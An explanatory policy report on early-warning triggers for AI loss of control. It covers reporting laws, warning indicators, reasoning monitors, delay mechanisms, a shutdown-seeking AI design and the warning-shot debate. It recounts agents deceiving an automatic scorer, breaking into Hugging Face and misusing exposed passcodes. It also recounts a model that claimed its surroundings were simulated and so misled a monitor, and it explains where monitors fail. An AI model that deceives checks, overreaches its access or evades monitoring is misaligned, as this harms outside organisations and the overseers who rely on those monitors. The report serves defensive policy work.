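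The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets earlier triggers than the Act does. It gives developers five days to report a cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure is enough to trigger a report, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). SB 53 allows 15 days to report, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

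| Rule | Event | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | No, the breach is enough | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | Yes | 10 days |
| SB 53 | Theft of weights | Yes, death or bodily injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent |
| SB 53 | Model deceives its developer to get around controls | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent |

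The code is optional. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance with the Act in other ways.

Even the shorter deadlines are too long to stop most thefts. At 50 gigabytes an hour, a thief can copy 2,000 gigabytes of weights in 40 hours, but the deadline for reporting the theft is 120 hours. A report can still help other people prepare, though. OpenAI took about four weeks to tell the Australian agency about its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal. If a law had required OpenAI to tell victims within five days, the agency would have known about the flaw more than three weeks earlier.

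An attack like the one on Hugging Face can fall outside a harm-based definition. It caused no deaths or injuries and involved no theft of a frontier model's weights. Probably only SB 53's clause about deception could have applied, but the agents had mostly been trying to deceive an automatic scorer rather than OpenAI.

### Warning levels and tolerances

Intelligence agencies use lists of indicators to judge whether a threat is growing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts this method to AI with seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift in behaviour. Most of these describe how an AI acts, so they are process-based triggers. Unauthorised acquisition of resources is the closest to an outcome.

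The framework has warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, where people can no longer correct the AI and it causes large-scale harm. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes strategic concealment and measurable harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents falsified records and broke into a real company during a controlled test, so the attack fits parts of both levels. Officials who had planned a different response for each level would have lost time arguing about which one applied. The institute leaves specific countermeasures to later publications, so a high warning level can raise concern but doesn't yet trigger a set response.

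Neither the indicators nor the reporting laws work well for harm that never arrives as a single event. Gomez and colleagues call such a harm a "standing condition" and propose borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud every month and escalate only when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an unusual change in how common or severe a harm is.

This is one of the few proposals that could apply to gradual disempowerment. Gomez and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found a severe potential to disempower the user in fewer than one in 1,000. That share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. A regulator could set a limit on it, but companies would first have to agree on what to count. They would also need a fixed baseline, because a slow rise is hard to detect if the baseline rises with it, as happens with network traffic.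 The figure describes individual users, so it couldn't show whether a tax office or a parliament still controlled its own decisions.

An early trigger also works best with a response that causes little disruption. Moving the trigger earlier gives officials more time but less evidence, and that evidence may not justify the response they would need.

### Reading the model's reasoning

A process-based trigger can go off before an AI has changed anything outside its test environment. OpenAI reports that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That lead time is much longer than the 30 minutes within which the company aims to send an alert.

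OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what the agents had done, and OpenAI did not say which activity the monitor would have flagged. An alarm for violating a simple ban on outside contact could have gone off even earlier, but a reasoning monitor can also check an agent that is allowed to browse the web.

The monitoring is expensive. OpenAI runs small detectors on every token and passes suspicious activity to larger AI systems, which examine the full sequence of actions. Even with this division of labour, the overhead is 20%, so a company that spent $100 million running agents would pay about $20 million more to monitor them.

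In an earlier study of reasoning models, OpenAI found that monitoring the models' reasoning was substantially more effective in almost every setting than monitoring only their actions and final outputs. Results from Anthropic's tests on its own incidents were more mixed.

### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

Anthropic replayed three of its incidents through several monitors. Its new live monitors, which block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught the behaviour. This is encouraging but unsurprising, because Anthropic built these monitors after the incidents to catch attempts to escape from a test environment.

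Two monitors built for other purposes did less well. One, auto mode in Anthropic's coding tool, blocks dangerous actions but lets the agent continue. The other, an offline monitor, reviews a record afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Actions that auto mode would deny | Offline monitor, with the reasoning | Offline monitor, without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flags about 1% of actions and probably misses the incident | Flags about 50% of actions |
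| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack | No result published |
| Internal research model | 7% | Catches the incident | Probably misses the incident |

Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the offline monitor accepted this. The internal model eventually wrote that it had caused real harm, and the monitor flagged that statement. Removing the reasoning from the monitor's input would therefore have helped in the first case and hurt in the second. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and react if either run raised an alarm, which would probably have caught all three incidents. This would use more computing power and add false alarms.

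What happens after a flag matters as much as the share of actions flagged. When auto mode blocked Mythos 5, the model often tried a similar action and was sometimes blocked again, whereas Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack. If a single flag ended the run and flags were independent, even a monitor that caught 7% of harmful actions would have a 97% chance of stopping an attack within 50 actions. Flags probably aren't independent, though, because a misleading belief in the reasoning affects every action that follows from it.

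Ending runs at the first flag also stops legitimate work. If the monitor wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless actions, it would end 63% of legitimate runs of 1,000 actions.

Training can also weaken reasoning monitors by changing what models write. In spring 2026, Anthropic discovered that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the models' reasoning. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. A network meter doesn't rely on what the model writes, so it remains useful as a second alarm.

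### Making the harm slower

A designer can delay the point of no return instead of finding an earlier sign. For example, a cap on outgoing traffic slows the theft of model weights, and designers can similarly delay other actions that normally take effect at once.

If someone tricks an AI agent that pays a company's suppliers into paying a criminal, the money is gone in seconds. A 24-hour wait on payments above $10,000 would give staff a day to cancel. The criminal could split $1 million into payments just below that limit, so the company would also need a daily quota on the total. At $50,000 a day, the theft would take 20 days. But these rules would sometimes make the company pay an urgent bill late, and staff would ask for exceptions. If most payments became exceptions, the rules would no longer protect the company.

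Staged release can reveal a software flaw while it affects only a few systems. An operator with 1,000 power stations could install an update at 10 of them, wait two weeks, install it at another 100, and wait two more weeks before updating the remaining 890. If a flaw became apparent within the first two weeks, it would affect 1% of the stations instead of all of them. The stages would not catch a flaw that stayed idle until a date after the rollout. The delay also creates a security risk, because most stations would spend four weeks without a repair that attackers might already know about.

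A waiting period only helps if somebody uses it. OpenAI had two weeks between the June alert and the attack on Hugging Face, and its staff let the test continue. Some actions can't be delayed. Equipment that controls the voltage of a power grid has to act in under a second, so a delay would cause the harm it was meant to prevent. In a competitive market, a company that adds delays may also lose business to one that doesn't, unless a law applies to both.

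### Making the harm visible

A rule can also require a step that people will notice. In the United States, a law that changes the pay of members of Congress can't take effect until after the next election for the House of Representatives, so voters can react first. A constitution could treat any extension of a president's term the same way. That would make a legal seizure of power slower and easier to recognise, although a ruler who already controlled the courts might ignore the rule.

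For gradual disempowerment, an organisation could run regular drills without its AI. A tax office might work without it for one week each year and measure how many cases the staff could still decide correctly. If the number fell below a set level, the office would have to train people or take back some of the work from the AI. The drills would measure a loss of ability that would otherwise go unnoticed. Service would be slow that week, and the office would need to start the drills while it still had staff who knew the job. A drill also couldn't show whether politicians had become dependent on AI for deciding what the office should do.

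Separate sensors make it harder for an AI to hide such a step. After the July attack, OpenAI put two independent layers of network controls around its riskiest tests and designed them so the software being tested can't change its own limits. It is also setting traps for agents that stray. These measures are easier to justify in a test environment than in an ordinary office, where people and programs have many good reasons to contact each other.

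### An AI that wants to be switched off

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being switched off. The AI is kept in a weak enclosure with the off switch outside it, and a much stronger enclosure surrounds the weak one and the switch. Until the AI can get out of the weak enclosure, it does useful work, which is its second goal. Once it can get out, it presses the switch, which shows the developers that it has become dangerously capable.

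The weak enclosure needs an exit for every dangerous ability. For unrestricted internet access, the developers could set up a public web page that shuts the AI down after a single visit. For manipulation, they could use puzzles about what other people believe, which should be easier than manipulating a real person.

Conitzer also gives an informal proof that this would prevent developers from creating a dangerous AI, under four assumptions.

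1. Every dangerous combination of abilities is preceded by a weaker one that is enough to leave the inner enclosure.
2. The developers test an AI between those two levels before they build a dangerous one.
3. That AI leaves at once and presses the switch.
4. The developers then stop building stronger AI.

Suppose ability is measured by a single score, and an AI can leave the enclosure at 50 and becomes dangerous at 80. Developers who build models at 40, 60 and then 85 will see the model at 60 switch itself off, and won't build the one at 85 if they keep to the plan. Developers who go straight from 40 to 85 get no warning.

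The idea is attractive because the AI has no reason to hide its abilities. But it depends on the AI having the goal its developers intended, and training is an imperfect way to give it that goal. In July, OpenAI's agents used their internet access to pursue their test scores, and a shutdown page would have stopped them only if they had wanted to visit it.

The fourth assumption is also doubtful. Conitzer worries that developers would respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner enclosure and trying again. OpenAI did something similar in early July, when it rebuilt the server its agents had taken over and resumed the tests two days later. The shutdown itself could also do serious damage if the AI succeeds late, because by then a society might depend on it.

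### Will smaller failures come first?

If these early triggers fail, people might still learn from a warning shot. Optimists argue that AI systems will be clumsy before they are dangerous, so their first attempts to escape or gain power will be visible and survivable. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise expects loss of control to emerge gradually. Engineers have often learned from accidents. A fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, but NASA found the probable causes, changed the spacecraft, and later landed six crews on the Moon.

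Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the same example to argue that AI is different. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that NASA's engineers understood every part of the rocket. AI developers can't trace bad behaviour to the equivalent of a faulty wire, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it.

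They also doubt that a clear warning will come. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet. Its early misbehaviour will look harmless or contrived, and each slightly more competent attempt will seem familiar. They think a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any disaster people survive will probably involve a weaker AI. People may then draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might argue that the world needed more powerful AI to defend itself.

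Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to respond poorly even to a clear warning. COVID-19 drew the world's attention to pandemics, yet governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. They conclude that a warning helps mainly when people have already prepared a response.

The two sides disagree about two quantities. Let w be the number of survivable failures for each catastrophe, and r the share of those failures that lead to an effective fix. If the failures are independent, the chance that a fix comes before the first catastrophe is

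wr / (wr + 1)

The table uses invented values.

| Survivable failures per catastrophe | 30% lead to an effective fix | 3% lead to an effective fix |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86% | 38% |
| 1 | 23% | 3% |

Optimists expect values near the upper left corner. Yudkowsky and Soares expect both numbers to be low. For an AI that deliberately hides until it can win, w could be close to zero.

### The July attack as a test

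The attack on Hugging Face was a survivable failure that came before any catastrophe, so the optimists were right to that extent. But Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate it for METR and Redwood Research, gave her personal view that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Earlier cases had typically involved single agents that altered a test or looked up the answers. In July, hundreds of agents worked together for days on ways to deceive the scorer.

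Cotra thought agents would probably be able to set up a lasting hidden deployment inside an AI company within another six months. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring while its staff handed over more of their work. She also said this incident might be the last clear warning, because the agents had hidden their actions from a scorer and the next group might put the same effort into hiding from people.

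"Halfway" is a judgement, not a measurement. The agents made little effort to hide from OpenAI's staff, and the incident provides almost no evidence about whether AI could take control of a government or an army. But her reading weakens the hope for a long series of increasingly clear warnings. As AI gets better at concealment, people could notice fewer failures even as the danger grows.

There had also been a smaller warning that nobody used. In May, other OpenAI agents found exposed Hugging Face passcodes and used them to create a repository and a relay to the internet on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July attack, but it was a milder version of the same behaviour.

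### What the companies did with the warning

The response after July was stronger than Yudkowsky and Soares would have predicted. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Anthropic stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Both companies also built new monitoring tools. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's tools automatically pause an activity if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes, but OpenAI itself reports only that staff are expected to pause it.

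OpenAI cites both the attack and the evidence about Astra's hacking abilities as reasons for pausing Astra-class training. A pause on some models doesn't necessarily slow a company down much, since OpenAI moved most of the computing power it saved to other models.

As well as retraining the model, Anthropic investigated by deliberately training a version of Claude on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the ordinary models never did. Anthropic also found that extra training on how to accept failure reduced the kind of biased reasoning that Mythos 5 had shown. It now considers leaving out early versions of that training a mistake.

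Like an accident investigation, these experiments test a suspected cause, in this case by changing it and measuring the effect. But Anthropic found no single root cause, and its fixes have reduced the problem without removing it. In a simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so in 31% and 33%. Those rates may overstate the danger, since an automated tester was trying to provoke the behaviour and the models said they believed the exercise was simulated.

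The warning also exposed a gap in Anthropic's security planning. In April, before it knew of any of the incidents, Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to improve security and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort covered its own computing clusters and internal agents but not tests run by outside partners, where all four intrusions took place. Anthropic found the gap only after a handful of organisations had been broken into. With an engineered virus or a missile launch, the first failure to expose a gap could itself be the catastrophe.
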